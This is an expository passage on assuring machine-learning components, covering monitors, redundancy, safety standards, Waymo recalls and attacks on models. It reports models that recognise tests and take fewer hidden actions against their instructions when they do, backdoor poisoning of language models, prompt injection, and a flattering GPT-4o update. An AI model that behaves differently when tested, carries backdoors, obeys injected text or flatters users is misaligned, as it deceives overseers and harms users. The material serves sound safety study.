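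In Assurance 2.0, developers look for such objections themselves and must either answer them or openly accept them as remaining risks. Chen and colleagues note that companies sometimes write a safety case to document decisions they have already made. To make gaps easier to find, they propose a template that covers requirements, testing and the period after release, with questions about people, machines, methods, materials, measurements and the environment at each stage. A template like this could prompt someone to consider who uses the path, but that person would still have to think of wheelchairs.

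### Models that recognise a test

All of this evidence assumes that a system behaves the same way in tests as in use, which was not true of Volkswagen's diesel cars. In 2015, American regulators announced that the cars' software could detect an emissions test and reduce pollution while it lasted. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, but a language model can learn to tell tests from real use without anyone intending it, because test questions often look artificial. Joe Needham and colleagues measured this in 2025 with 1,000 conversations and task records, some from tests and some from real use. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro told them apart with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people and 0.5 for guessing. Both the model and people did better on records of agents carrying out tasks than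 on ordinary chats. More capable models have come out since, so the Gemini result may understate what current models can do.

Test results can mislead if a model recognises the test and behaves differently because of it. In a 2025 study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, Bronson Schoen and colleagues found that models took fewer hidden actions against their instructions when they identified the situation as a test. A developer who sees no dangerous replies in 3,000 test conversations can normally conclude that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. If the model recognises those conversations as tests, that limit may not hold for real users, and another 3,000 of the same kind would not help. The developer would need test conversations that the model cannot distinguish from real ones, or records of what it does after release.

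## Safeguards around a learned component

Tests alone seldom show that a learned component is reliable enough, so engineers also try to make its failures less harmful. Varshney and Alemzadeh group the methods into four strategies: inherently safe design, safety reserves, safe failure and procedural safeguards. They took the list from Niklas Möller and Sven Ove Hansson, who had compared safety practice across many branches of engineering.

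### Inherently safe design

An inherently safe design eliminates the hazard. For example, a helium airship can't burn the way a hydrogen one can. Equipment that keeps hydrogen from igniting only controls the danger, and it may break. IEC 61508 puts inherently safe design first, ahead of protective devices and information for users, according to ISO/IEC's technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024). The report covers AI only in protective devices.

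For machine learning, Varshney and Alemzadeh recommend models that people can read and input variables that cause the outcome rather than merely correlate with it. Varshney's group at IBM used a readable model, a list of rules, to predict which employees would resign within six months. Some rules turned out to depend on contracts that obliged staff from an acquired company to stay for a fixed period. The pattern was real but would not hold in future. Varshney and Alemzadeh argue that adding an explanation to an opaque model afterwards is no substitute for a readable model, because the explanation is not the rule that produces the predictions.

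Inherently safe design carries over only partly to machine learning. Replacing hydrogen with helium removes all the hydrogen, but deleting a variable may leave its information in other variables correlated with it. In a project on loans for solar panels in rural India, applicants' surnames improved the predictions by a couple of percentage points but also revealed religion and caste. Dropping the surnames would not ensure fair decisions. Nobody has a human-readable rule for detecting pedestrians from pixels, either. For vehicles, the inherently safe choices are mostly outside the model. For example, the hospital shuttle described earlier moves at about 1.4 m/s, so gentle braking at 2 m/s² stops it within half a metre.

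### Safety reserves

A cable that can hold 30 tonnes and never carries more than 10 has a safety factor of 3 and a safety margin of 20 tonnes. With a learned component, the uncertain "load" is the mix of cases it will meet. Varshney and Alemzadeh call this unknown $\theta$. If $R(h,\theta)$ is the average loss of model $h$ and $R^*(\theta)$ is the loss of the best model for that mix, a designer who wants a reserve picks the model with the smallest value of

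$$\max_{\theta}\,\big[R(h,\theta) - R^*(\theta)\big].$$

The diagnostic model from the section on defined conditions is wrong on 1% of common cases and 20% of rare ones. Suppose the only alternative is wrong on 2% of common cases and 5% of rare ones, and rare cases make up between 1% and 20% of a hospital's patients.

| Share of rare cases | Errors, original model | Errors, alternative |
|---|---|---|
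| 1% | 1.19% | 2.03% |
| 20% | 4.8% | 2.6% |

At worst, the original model does 2.2 percentage points worse than the better choice, while the alternative does only 0.84 points worse. The designer picks the alternative and accepts extra errors at the hospital with few rare cases in exchange for the reserve.

Engineers can measure a cable's strength by loading it until it snaps, but someone has to guess the range of $\theta$. If patients arrive with a disease that neither group of cases included, the calculation provides no safety reserve.

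### Redundancy and shared causes

Duplicating parts is another way to build a reserve. Suppose a car has two independent channels for detecting pedestrians, and each fails once in 1,000 demands. They fail together once in $1{,}000 \times 1{,}000$, or a million, demands. Now suppose that 10% of each channel's failures have a cause that disables both. The probability of a joint failure becomes

$$0.1 \times 10^{-3} + (0.9 \times 10^{-3})^2 \approx 1.01 \times 10^{-4},$$

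or about once in 10,000 demands, a hundred times as often. Almost all of this comes from the first term, so a third channel with the same weakness would hardly help. Cutting the shared fraction to 1% would make joint failures about nine times rarer.

Two networks trained on similar data can make the same mistakes for many reasons. If both data sets lack wheelchairs, neither network learns to recognise them, and if the same annotators overlooked people in dark clothes, both networks learn to overlook them. Some pictures are also hard for any model. In 2025 Elliot Kim and colleagues compared the mistakes of more than 350 language models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with three wrong options, random mistakes would coincide only a third of the time. Large, accurate models made highly correlated errors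 even when they came from different companies. The study didn't isolate the effect of training data, and camera software may behave differently, but the results are a strong reason not to multiply error rates as if they were independent.

Separate teams do not guarantee independent failures either, even for hand-written software. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported an experiment in which 27 programmers separately wrote the same program and each version ran a million tests. More than one version failed on 1,255 of the tests, about ten times as many as independent failures would have produced.

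TR 5469, which the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted in full as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), therefore suggests varying the teams, labelling rules, training data, sensors, hardware and type of AI as much as possible. It also suggests using simulation to show that redundant networks have no common cause of failure. That test is demanding because the simulator must include even the causes nobody has thought of, and many trials are needed. By the $3/n$ rule, showing that two networks fail together less than once in a million demands takes 3 million independent trials without a joint failure.

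### Monitors that can override the model

A system that fails safely remains safe when it stops doing its job. A fuse cuts the current, and a train stops when its driver lets go of the dead man's switch. The equivalent for a classifier is the *reject option*, in which the model gives no answer and a person decides.

Models usually decline to choose a label when an input lies close to the boundary between two labels. Varshney and Alemzadeh note that this works only where there were plenty of training examples. The IBM data might contain one employee in Australia who had gone 17 years without promotion, and nobody similar. The model's boundary in that region would rest on no evidence, so an input's distance from it would mean little. The safe course is to send every such case to a person. Human review is practical for personnel files but not for a camera system that has to react within milliseconds.

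For faster systems, engineers often add a *monitor*, a simple program that can override the learned component. The monitor compares the component's output, or the state of the whole system, with fixed limits and takes over when something falls outside them. The shields described earlier are one kind of monitor. Engineers can assign the strictest safety requirements to the monitor because it is short enough to review and prove correct. But *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) stresses that the monitor must be able to intervene for every kind of failure the learned component can have. Otherwise, the learned component must still meet some of the safety requirements itself, and that is difficult to show.

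According to TR 5469, if the limits are too tight, the system behaves like the limiter and the benefit of using machine learning is lost.

One of the simulated failures that Yang and Wang studied shows how an intervention proceeds:

1. The car turns a corner into low sun, and glare saturates the camera for about 1.5 seconds.
2. The network had been reporting a nearby pedestrian. For 12 frames it reports nobody, and gives no error signal.
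3. The monitor has stored the pedestrian's earlier positions. Its check finds that the pedestrian vanished from the output without leaving the area in front of the car.
4. The monitor raises a flag, which can start an emergency stop.

Suppose the car is travelling at 10 m/s, the pedestrian is 20 m ahead, and the car can brake at 5 m/s². It needs 10 m to stop. If the car brakes when the flag goes up after half a second, it has covered 5 m and stops with 5 m to spare. If it waits until the glare has passed, it covers 15 m before braking and hits the pedestrian at about 7 m/s.

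Yang and Wang counted warnings, not avoided collisions. The warning in the glare case also depended on luck, because the network had detected the pedestrian before the glare. If someone had first come into view during the glare, the monitor would have had no earlier detection to compare against. Yang and Wang propose a new rule that no real pedestrian may be labelled "statue", to catch the mislabelled pedestrians that the monitor missed. A simulator can provide the correct labels needed to check this rule, but on a street the monitor would need a second detector, which would make errors too.

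A monitor that intervenes needlessly is also a hazard, since sudden braking on a clear motorway can cause a crash. The braking delay in Uber's Tempe car was meant to prevent this kind of needless braking.

### Safe fallbacks, and systems that have none

An override is useful only if the system has something safer to do. Yang and Wang list three possibilities. A *fail-safe* system enters a minimal-risk state, such as standing still. A *fail-operational* system switches to a backup, preferably a simple one without AI. A *fail-degraded* system keeps operating more cautiously, for example by driving slower and staying farther from the car ahead.

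The monitor also has to act while the system is still in its feasible set, because after that even an accurate warning comes too late.

Stopping, the usual fallback for cars, isn't always safe. A car that stops on a railway crossing is in more danger than before, and robotaxis in San Francisco got in the way of emergency crews by stopping. People can also trigger a fallback on purpose.

Safe fallbacks are harder to provide in surgery. Varshney and Alemzadeh mention restarting the robot, finishing by hand or postponing the operation, but each leaves the patient on the table in the meantime. They report that robots with such fallbacks have still been involved in minor injuries and interrupted operations.

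An aircraft cannot safely stop in mid-flight, so its fallback has to be another way of flying. That fallback failed on Air France Flight 447 on 1 June 2009. According to the French investigators, ice crystals probably blocked the aircraft's speed probes. All three probes were the same type, so the redundancy gave no protection against icing. The autopilot disconnected when the speed readings disagreed, as its designers intended, and left the pilots to fly by hand at night over the Atlantic. They raised the nose until the wings stalled and did not recognise the stall. The aircraft hit the water less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board. No learned component was involved, but a learned autopilot with the same fallback would have the same weakness.

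### Procedural safeguards and the human supervisor

Procedural safeguards are measures outside the machine, such as audits, training and posted warnings. Varshney and Alemzadeh add two for machine learning: interfaces that stop inexperienced users from setting up a model wrongly, and open data that outsiders can inspect. Outsiders need the data as well as the code because a model's behaviour depends on both.

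Developers often rely above all on a person to watch the system and step in. The drivers in Tempe and in one of the Mustang Mach-E crashes were looking at screens. Experiments suggest that the task itself is hard, so carelessness may not fully explain these lapses.

One difficulty with handing control back to a person is the time it takes. In 2017 Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked 26 drivers in a motorway simulator to take over from an automated car, and they needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. At 70 mph, the car covers about 60 m in the shorter time and 800 m in the longer. The requests were not urgent, so drivers might well respond faster in an emergency, but they would also have less time to understand what is happening.

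People who trust a machine can miss its mistakes even when they have more time. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists chose the right category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Among the very experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. A supervisor who sees the model's answer is not an independent channel, because the model's mistake can cause the supervisor's. Asking supervisors for their own judgement before showing them the model's answer would reduce this effect, but it means doing the work twice.

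Safety ratings nevertheless often depend on the supervisor. ISO 26262 rates a hazard by how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises and how easily people can control it. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) applies these criteria to a hands-off steering feature that mistakenly switches on beside a motorway instead of on it. The paper rates the harm as severe but probably survivable, the situation as improbable and the event as "normally controllable". For that combination, the standard assigns no safety level and requires only ordinary quality management. Rating the event as difficult to control would have resulted in level A, the lowest of four safety levels.

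Abbaspour and colleagues, engineers at Qualcomm, argue that hands-off driving undermines the assumption behind such ratings, because drivers may not know where the feature is meant to work. They didn't test any drivers. In their analysis, the developer must still investigate the same hazard further under ISO 21448, which has no exemption for hazards that ISO 26262 leaves to quality management.

### What the standards prescribe

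TR 5469 distinguishes three uses of AI. A learned component can carry out a safety function, as when a neural network triggers the emergency brakes. A conventional safety function can protect people from equipment that AI controls, which is the monitor pattern. Engineers can also use AI as a tool to design a safety function that contains no AI.

The report also sorts the technology into classes. Class I is AI that engineers can develop and review under existing safety standards, such as a simple formula whose parameters they set by hand. Class II needs additional methods, which engineers can identify. The report lists no adequate methods for Class III, so it allows this technology only outside safety functions, with enough separation, for instance in a software sandbox, to keep it from influencing them. The report leaves developers to determine whether a particular deep network belongs in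 Class II or Class III, which is often the point in dispute.

TR 5469 is informative and sets no binding requirements. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will have one part each for requirements, guidance and examples. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the requirements are meant to be used with existing functional safety standards. The comment period on the committee draft of the examples closed on 11 April 2026, and ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* lists no later stage. In May, Belliardi (2026), in *IEC TC 65 Industrial-process measurement, control and automation*, still listed all three parts as in progress.

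Carmakers have a more specific document, ISO/PAS 8800, which ISO (2024) published to supplement ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. Its life cycle starts with safety requirements for the AI system and an argument for why meeting them would make the system safe. Developers derive data requirements from these and record which safety requirement each one serves. They then train the model, test it against its requirements, test it again inside the larger system and monitor it in use. If the model cannot meet a requirement, they can change the system around it, for example by narrowing the operating conditions or adding another kind of sensor. In October 2026, ISO registered projects to develop a full international standard on the subject, including *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2*, which will contain the general requirements.

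### A battery-charge estimator

Skoglund and colleagues, at the Swedish research institute RISE, tried using ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 together on a network that estimates how full an electric car's battery is. An estimate that is too low can lead to overcharging, which may overheat the battery and release gas into the passenger compartment.

A conventional monitor alongside the network reads the battery's voltage and temperature and can block the network's estimate before the battery overheats uncontrollably. ISO 26262 applies to the monitor and ISO/PAS 8800 to the network, so the two components need different kinds of evidence.

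The researchers tested how the network responds to faulty inputs by fixing single bits in its voltage, current and temperature readings at 0 or 1. Voltage faults caused the largest errors. Fixing bits at 0 changed the temperature readings the most, but these temperature faults changed the network's estimates the least, so the size of an input fault was a poor guide to its effect. One voltage fault had no effect until the battery had fallen to about 44% charge, so a test on a full battery would not have revealed it.

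The study did not test the monitor, which is the most important part. The network had also trained only on discharging batteries, although the worst hazard arises during charging. Both the monitor and the network use the voltage, and if they get it from the same sensor, one fault could make the network's estimate too low and also hide the overcharging from the monitor's voltage check. That would leave only the temperature check, which doesn't react until the battery is getting hot.

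### From the vehicle's hazards to the model's requirements

*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that someone has already turned the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component. According to the paper, nobody has done this for cars that drive themselves under certain conditions and ask the driver to take over when those conditions end.

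Abbaspour and colleagues give an example that supports this criticism, though they present it as a demonstration of the method. They derive requirements for a component that checks whether a car is still inside its operational domain. The component must compute a confidence score at least five times a second. If the score falls below 0.80, the car must alert the driver and start slowing down within 100 milliseconds. The component must also classify the car's position correctly at least 99% of the time, with no more than one false classification in ten hours.

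At five scores a second, the learned component produces 180,000 scores in ten hours, and an error rate of 1% would make 1,800 of them wrong. To meet the limit of one error in ten hours, it would need an accuracy of about 99.9994%, unless other software filtered out nearly all the errors.

Neither figure is derived from a limit for the vehicle. Abbaspour and colleagues mention one undesired event per million kilometres as an example of such a limit. At 100 km/h, one false classification in ten hours is one per 1,000 km, so the car would meet that limit only if at most one in 1,000 false classifications led to an undesired event. That proportion depends on the roads, the traffic and the driver. Abbaspour and colleagues propose to measure the risk by testing and to tighten the requirements if it is too high, for instance by raising the confidence threshold from 0.80 to 0.85. This is sensible,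 but testing for rare failures requires a large number of trials.

Language models in cars widen the gap. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) finds the solutions in ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 incomplete for them. One problem is that ISO/PAS 8800 has only a few short sections on *value alignment*, meaning whether the model acts in line with what people want. Another is delay. If a model takes two seconds to answer, a car at 20 m/s travels 40 m in that time, which is its full stopping distance in the earlier example. The carmaker may also be unable to inspect a model that another company trained, and so depend on that company for evidence about it.

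## Updates and repairs after release

People discover many faults only once a product is in use. A security hole in ordinary code is usually easier to repair than something a model has learned wrongly, because engineers can find the faulty lines and test the correction.

### Patching and retraining

Heartbleed, made public in April 2014, was a flaw in OpenSSL, software that many websites used to encrypt their traffic. A visitor's computer could send the server a short message, state its length and ask for it back. The server didn't check the stated length, so someone who sent three letters and claimed to have sent 64,000 got back the three letters and whatever came next in the server's memory, which could include passwords. The patch added a few lines of code that discard such requests. An engineer can test it by sending a false length and checking that nothing comes back, and can read the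 new lines to confirm that they don't affect ordinary requests.

When a pedestrian detector overlooks wheelchairs, the fault lies in millions of adjustable numbers that also help it detect everyone else, not in a particular line of code. Developers usually collect pictures of wheelchairs and train the model again, which changes many of those numbers. They can then test it on new pictures of wheelchairs, but they also have to repeat all the other tests, because nobody can tell from the numbers which other answers have changed.

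Sijie Yan and colleagues measured such changes in 2021 on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. An older classifier mislabelled about 30% of the test photographs and its larger replacement about 25%. Yet the replacement mislabelled about 4% of the photographs that the old classifier had got right, counted as a share of the whole test set. The researchers call these *negative flips*, and corrected mistakes are positive flips. The two are related by

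$$\text{new error} - \text{old error} = \text{negative flips} - \text{positive flips},$$

so the replacement must have corrected mistakes on 9% or 10% of the photographs. The average score shows only the difference.

The replacement had a different design, so it was not strictly a repair. But retraining the same design from a different random starting point also changes individual answers. Yan and colleagues reduced the negative flips by training the new model to match the old model's outputs, especially on examples the old model got right, but some flips remained.

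If engineers retrained the hospital shuttle described earlier on wheelchairs, the 30,000 staged crossings would have tested a model no longer in use. They could run the new model on the recorded footage overnight, but they would find only the negative flips that occur in that footage.

### Waymo and the school buses

Drivers in Georgia and Texas generally have to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for one, then drove around the front of it, past the stop arm and near children who were getting off. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, opened an investigation on 17 October. In *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), NHTSA said that similar incidents were likely to have happened before, because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week.

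In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traces the fault to a release dated 20 August 2025, which changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. The software already had features that keep the car from obstructing priority vehicles such as buses, and these had not caused the problem before. After the release, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove on. The original fault was therefore itself a regression, in which a change to one part of the software made another part dangerous. Waymo does not say whether the new prediction method was learned.

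Engineers identified the behaviour in October. Waymo installed a fix in every affected car between 5 and 17 November, so that getting out of the way no longer took priority over waiting for the bus. On 10 December it filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. It knew of 12 traffic citations for the behaviour and no collisions.

The school district in Austin, Texas, had meanwhile documented 19 violations and asked Waymo to stay off the roads while children were travelling to and from school. Tanya Topka, who directs the regulator's defects office, asked the company whether it had done so or planned to. Waymo declined to suspend service because it believed its fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). By mid-January the district's count had risen to 24, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles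 Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

One of the later incidents, on 12 January 2026, had a different immediate cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, describes how an empty Waymo car stopped for a bus in Austin and prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to say whether the bus had active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles passed the bus. The incident was a failure of Waymo's system, which includes the remote staff, but it doesn't show that the November software fix had failed.

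On 6 November 2026 the regulator closed its first investigation and opened a *recall query*, which examines whether a recall solved the problem. The query covers 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents the regulator had identified happened after the fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements around school buses and had received no citations since March. St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (2026) reports that Waymo also said it would answer the regulator's questions and welcomed further discussion of how recall procedures should apply to software that changes over time.

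Neither side's figures show whether the repair worked. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the fix was complete, and roughly 35 school weeks followed before the query. If there were 10 incidents before the fix and 15 after it, for example, most would have come after the fix even though the weekly rate had fallen from 1.1 to 0.4. The real total is confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Waymo's figure is also weak because the months since March include the summer holidays and a car is cited only if someone catches it.

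The regulator has not yet determined what caused the later incidents. The fix may have been incomplete, another part of the software may be at fault, or remote assistants may have made more mistakes. The case shows how hard it is to demonstrate that a repair worked, although it does not prove a fault in learning. Waymo could replay the 12 cited encounters in a simulator and confirm that the car now waits. But if cars had been passing illegally in one encounter out of 1,000, showing with 95% confidence that the rate had fallen at least tenfold would take about 30,000 encounters without a violation.

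### Monitoring in use

To compare two versions of its software, a company has to log which version each car was running. Investigators also need to know what the sensors recorded, what the software identified, what the car did and what any remote assistant told it. Because continuous video from thousands of cars is too much to review, companies often save the minutes around events such as hard braking or a request for help.

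A car that drives past a school bus may trigger none of these. If its software mistakes an active stop arm for an inactive one, it may not mark the event as unusual. Waymo's field monitoring did catch the first known case of the August fault, in which a car slowed to 5 mph and then proceeded, even though nobody had issued a citation. In Austin, cameras on the buses provided separate evidence that did not depend on the car's software recognizing the stop arm correctly.

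A company must also decide how many events should trigger an investigation. One is enough if the event is severe. For less severe events, suppose a fleet normally averages two a week, independently of one another, and the company investigates any week with six or more. Even if the true rate hasn't changed, it will investigate about once every 60 weeks. If an update triples the true rate, the company has a 55% chance of noticing in the first week and an 80% chance within two. Lowering the threshold to five increases the first-week chance to 71%, but raises false alarms to about one every 19 weeks.

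At Waymo, a Field Safety Committee can restrict driving immediately, and a Safety Board decides on recalls. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes a case in which both acted. In April 2026, six cars drove past closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix, and the committee restricted freeway driving until the company had improved its handling of closures. On 18 May, seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes near San Francisco, and the committee imposed restrictions again the next day. In June, the board decided on a recall. Waymo updated the software to recognise construction zones better and to slow down when the car might be in one, and began returning to freeways on 25 June.

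Eight more incidents occurred in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. None caused a collision or an injury. This time California's Department of Motor Vehicles intervened, changing Waymo's permit on 11 November to bar it from freeways and calling the repeated incursions an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then withdrew from freeways in every market, as Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. A new recall covers all 4,488 vehicles, and its remedy for now is to keep them off freeways.

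Monitoring matters partly because the tests required for a permit are short. California DMV rules require a manufacturer of ordinary-sized vehicles to certify at least 50,000 autonomous test miles on public roads. At two million miles a week, Waymo's fleet covered that distance in about four hours.

The National Academies committee wants developers to use what they learn from monitoring. When a system encounters a new kind of vehicle, developers should collect examples of it, retrain the perception software and adjust the driving software to match. They should also collect separate data to check the result. Each round is another update that can introduce regressions.

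Sometimes the best repair is to restore the previous version. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that had done well in automated tests and in trials with a small share of users. The update flattered people and encouraged their doubts and impulsive plans, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. A company can restore an earlier version quickly if it controls every copy, as Waymo and OpenAI do, but not if customers have downloaded the model.

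### Approving a model that will change

Regulators traditionally approve a fixed product, so a developer who retrains a model every few months could need a new approval each time. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets medical device makers avoid this with a *predetermined change control plan*. Congress created the legal basis in December 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance for AI in December 2024 and revised it in August 2025.

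In a plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make and assesses their benefits and risks. It also sets out how it will collect data, retrain the model, and test and release each change. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, though a change outside the plan may need one.

Suppose the maker of a melanoma classifier plans to retrain it on pictures from new cameras. Under the plan, the maker can release a new version only if it finds at least 90% of cancers overall and in each group of skin tones. A new version raises the overall figure from 92% to 94% but lowers the figure for people with dark skin from 91% to 87%, so the maker can't release it. Such a rule catches regressions only in groups that someone thought to list, and each group needs enough test patients to distinguish a drop of a few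 points from chance.

The EU's AI Act similarly requires a new conformity assessment after a *substantial modification* to a high-risk system. This is a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance with the Act's requirements or alters its intended purpose. If a system keeps learning after release, changes that the provider specified in advance do not count. A company that substantially modifies someone else's high-risk system takes on the provider's duties.

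The phrase "affects compliance" is hard to interpret. The AI Act requires appropriate accuracy, so a retrained model that does worse for one group could count as substantially modified even if its average accuracy improves. Officials review the plan beforehand under the FDA's scheme, but many providers under the AI Act assess their own systems and would make this judgement themselves, at least at first. The Act's high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until August 2028 at the latest for AI built into products such as medical devices.

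European Commission guidelines from July 2025 give a separate test for general-purpose models. A company that modifies another company's model generally becomes a provider itself if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

### Patching and certification

Security specialists want to install patches quickly because attackers can compare the old and new code to find the flaw that was fixed. Microsoft patched a flaw in Windows in March 2017. Two months later WannaCry, a malicious program that exploited that flaw, disrupted about a third of the hospital trusts in England.

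Safety certification discourages changes to a system, because evidence about one version may not apply to the next. Suppose 10,000 machines receive a patch every month and engineers discard all earlier operating evidence each time. The machines then run each version for a total of about 7.3 million hours. Even if no failures occur, the $3/n$ rule gives an upper limit of about $4 \times 10^{-7}$ failures per hour, which is low enough for safety integrity level 2 but not for level 3 or 4. Engineers can keep more of the old evidence if they can show that a patch does not affect the safety function, for example because the network software runs on a separate processor.

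Hasty updates can also cause damage. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including some in hospitals.

American regulators deal with the conflict by generally not requiring new clearance for a medical device change whose only effect is to strengthen security, though the manufacturer must still test and document it. The 2022 law requires makers of connected devices to supply patches on a regular schedule, and as soon as possible for critical vulnerabilities that could cause uncontrolled risks. FDA guidance from 2016 encourages manufacturers to tell customers about an uncontrolled risk within 30 days and fix it within 60.

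Sometimes the FDA has to weigh the danger of an attack against the danger of the update meant to prevent it. In August 2017 it approved a security update for about 465,000 Abbott pacemakers in the United States. Nobody had reported an attack on a patient's device. Experience with earlier updates suggested that 0.003% of devices would stop working completely, or about 14 if every patient had the update. The FDA advised patients to discuss the update with their doctors rather than telling everyone to have it, and suggested that those who depended on their pacemaker have it done where a temporary pacemaker was available.

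The exemption for security patches suits learned components less well. Adversarial training can make a diagnostic model less accurate on ordinary images, so its manufacturer still has to show that patients are no worse off, however urgent the security problem is.

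## Attacks that cause harm, and AI agents that attack unprompted

An attack on a diagnostic model can lead to a wrong diagnosis as well as a stolen record, so the model's security patches matter to patients. When an attack leads to a wrong diagnosis, an adversary breaks a security property and the system then enters an unacceptable state. In 2026, AI agents broke into other organisations' computers although nobody had meant them to. These break-ins are hard to classify as either accidents or attacks.

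### Three kinds of attack

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered to make a model err. It can be a photograph with changes too slight to notice, and the National Academies committee reports that stickers on real objects also work. Slight changes can have a large effect because a model combines thousands of numbers. For example, a simple model might multiply each number in a picture by a weight and add up the results. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers. Suppose every weight is 0.05 or −0.05, and each number can go up or down by 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. Random changes mostly cancel out and typically move the total by about 0.08. An attacker who knows the weights can choose changes that all move the total in the same direction, which shifts it by 4.6, about 55 times as far.

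In *data poisoning*, the attacker tampers with the training data. For example, an attacker might add pictures of stop signs with a yellow square stuck on them and label those pictures "speed limit". The trained model would read ordinary stop signs correctly but misread any with a yellow square. Ordinary tests would miss this *backdoor* because no test picture contains the square. In 2025 Alexandra Souly and colleagues found that about 250 poisoned documents could plant a backdoor in language models of very different sizes, even though the largest had trained on far more clean text. Their backdoor only made the models produce gibberish, so a more harmful one might take more documents.

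In *prompt injection*, an attacker hides an instruction in outside text that a language model reads, such as an email or a web page, and the model follows it as if the user had written it. Ordinary programs can keep commands separate from data, but a language model receives both as one stream of text. Lin and colleagues point out that a safety flaw can cause this security failure, since a model that relies too readily on its input is easier to manipulate. A repair can also introduce a new vulnerability.

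| Attack | Security property that fails | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial example | Integrity of the model's answers | A car drives past a stop sign and hits someone |
| Data poisoning | Integrity of the training data | A diagnostic model misses cancers in pictures with a certain mark |
| Prompt injection | Integrity of the model's instructions, often also confidentiality | A hospital's agent changes a dose or sends records to a stranger |

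An attack does not always cause the harm in the last column, as Qi and colleagues note. A car that misreads a stop sign may still stop if its map shows the junction.

### Robustness scores and certificates

The committee's figure of about 70% for resistance to altered images comes from RobustBench, a public ranking of image classifiers. Its standard test is AutoAttack, which *VanillaBench* (2026) describes as a combination of four attack methods. In the best-known version, the images are small photographs in ten classes, and the attack may change each colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255. An ordinary classifier labels about 95% of the unaltered images correctly and almost none of the altered ones.

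*Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten models from the ranking with scores between 43.21% and 70.69%. The highest-scoring of the ten dates from 2023 and is right about 93% of the time on unaltered pictures. Out of 100 pictures, it gets about 7 wrong without an attack and another 22 or 23 wrong because of the attack. In 2024 Brian Bartoldson and colleagues reached about 74%. They estimated that even people would level off near 90%, because some of the alterations change what the picture shows. The gap between 74% and 90% is still large, and the task is far simpler than driving. The 2023 method scored only about 43% when there were 100 classes instead of ten.

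These scores are upper limits, since someone may find an attack that works better than the four in the test. A *robustness certificate* gives a lower limit. It is a proof that no change to a particular input $x$ can alter the model's answer if the size of the change is at most $r$, the radius. This holds even for attacks that nobody has invented yet. *Randomised smoothing*, which Jeremy Cohen and colleagues developed in 2019, is a partial exception to the rule that such proofs do not scale to large networks. The network classifies many copies of the picture with random noise added, and the most common answer wins. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the winner's share of the votes is $p$, the radius is

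$$r = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 99\%$, $r$ is about 1.16. The votes are only a sample, so the certificate has a small chance of being wrong, and the noise makes the classifier less accurate.

The radius limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A sticker that changes 100 colour values by 0.5 each has a size of

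$$\sqrt{100 \times 0.5^2} = 5,$$

so the certificate does not cover it. Nor does it cover a tilted sign or any picture other than $x$. Like the proof for a single unit described earlier, it also does not promise that the answer is right.

### When safety and security measures conflict

When the power fails, a fire door with an electric lock should open so that people can escape. But a thief could then get in by cutting the power, so for security the door should stay locked. Builders usually resolve this by keeping the door locked from the outside and fitting a bar on the inside that lets anyone out. This doesn't work in a secure psychiatric ward, because the people who must be able to escape a fire are the people the lock is meant to keep in.

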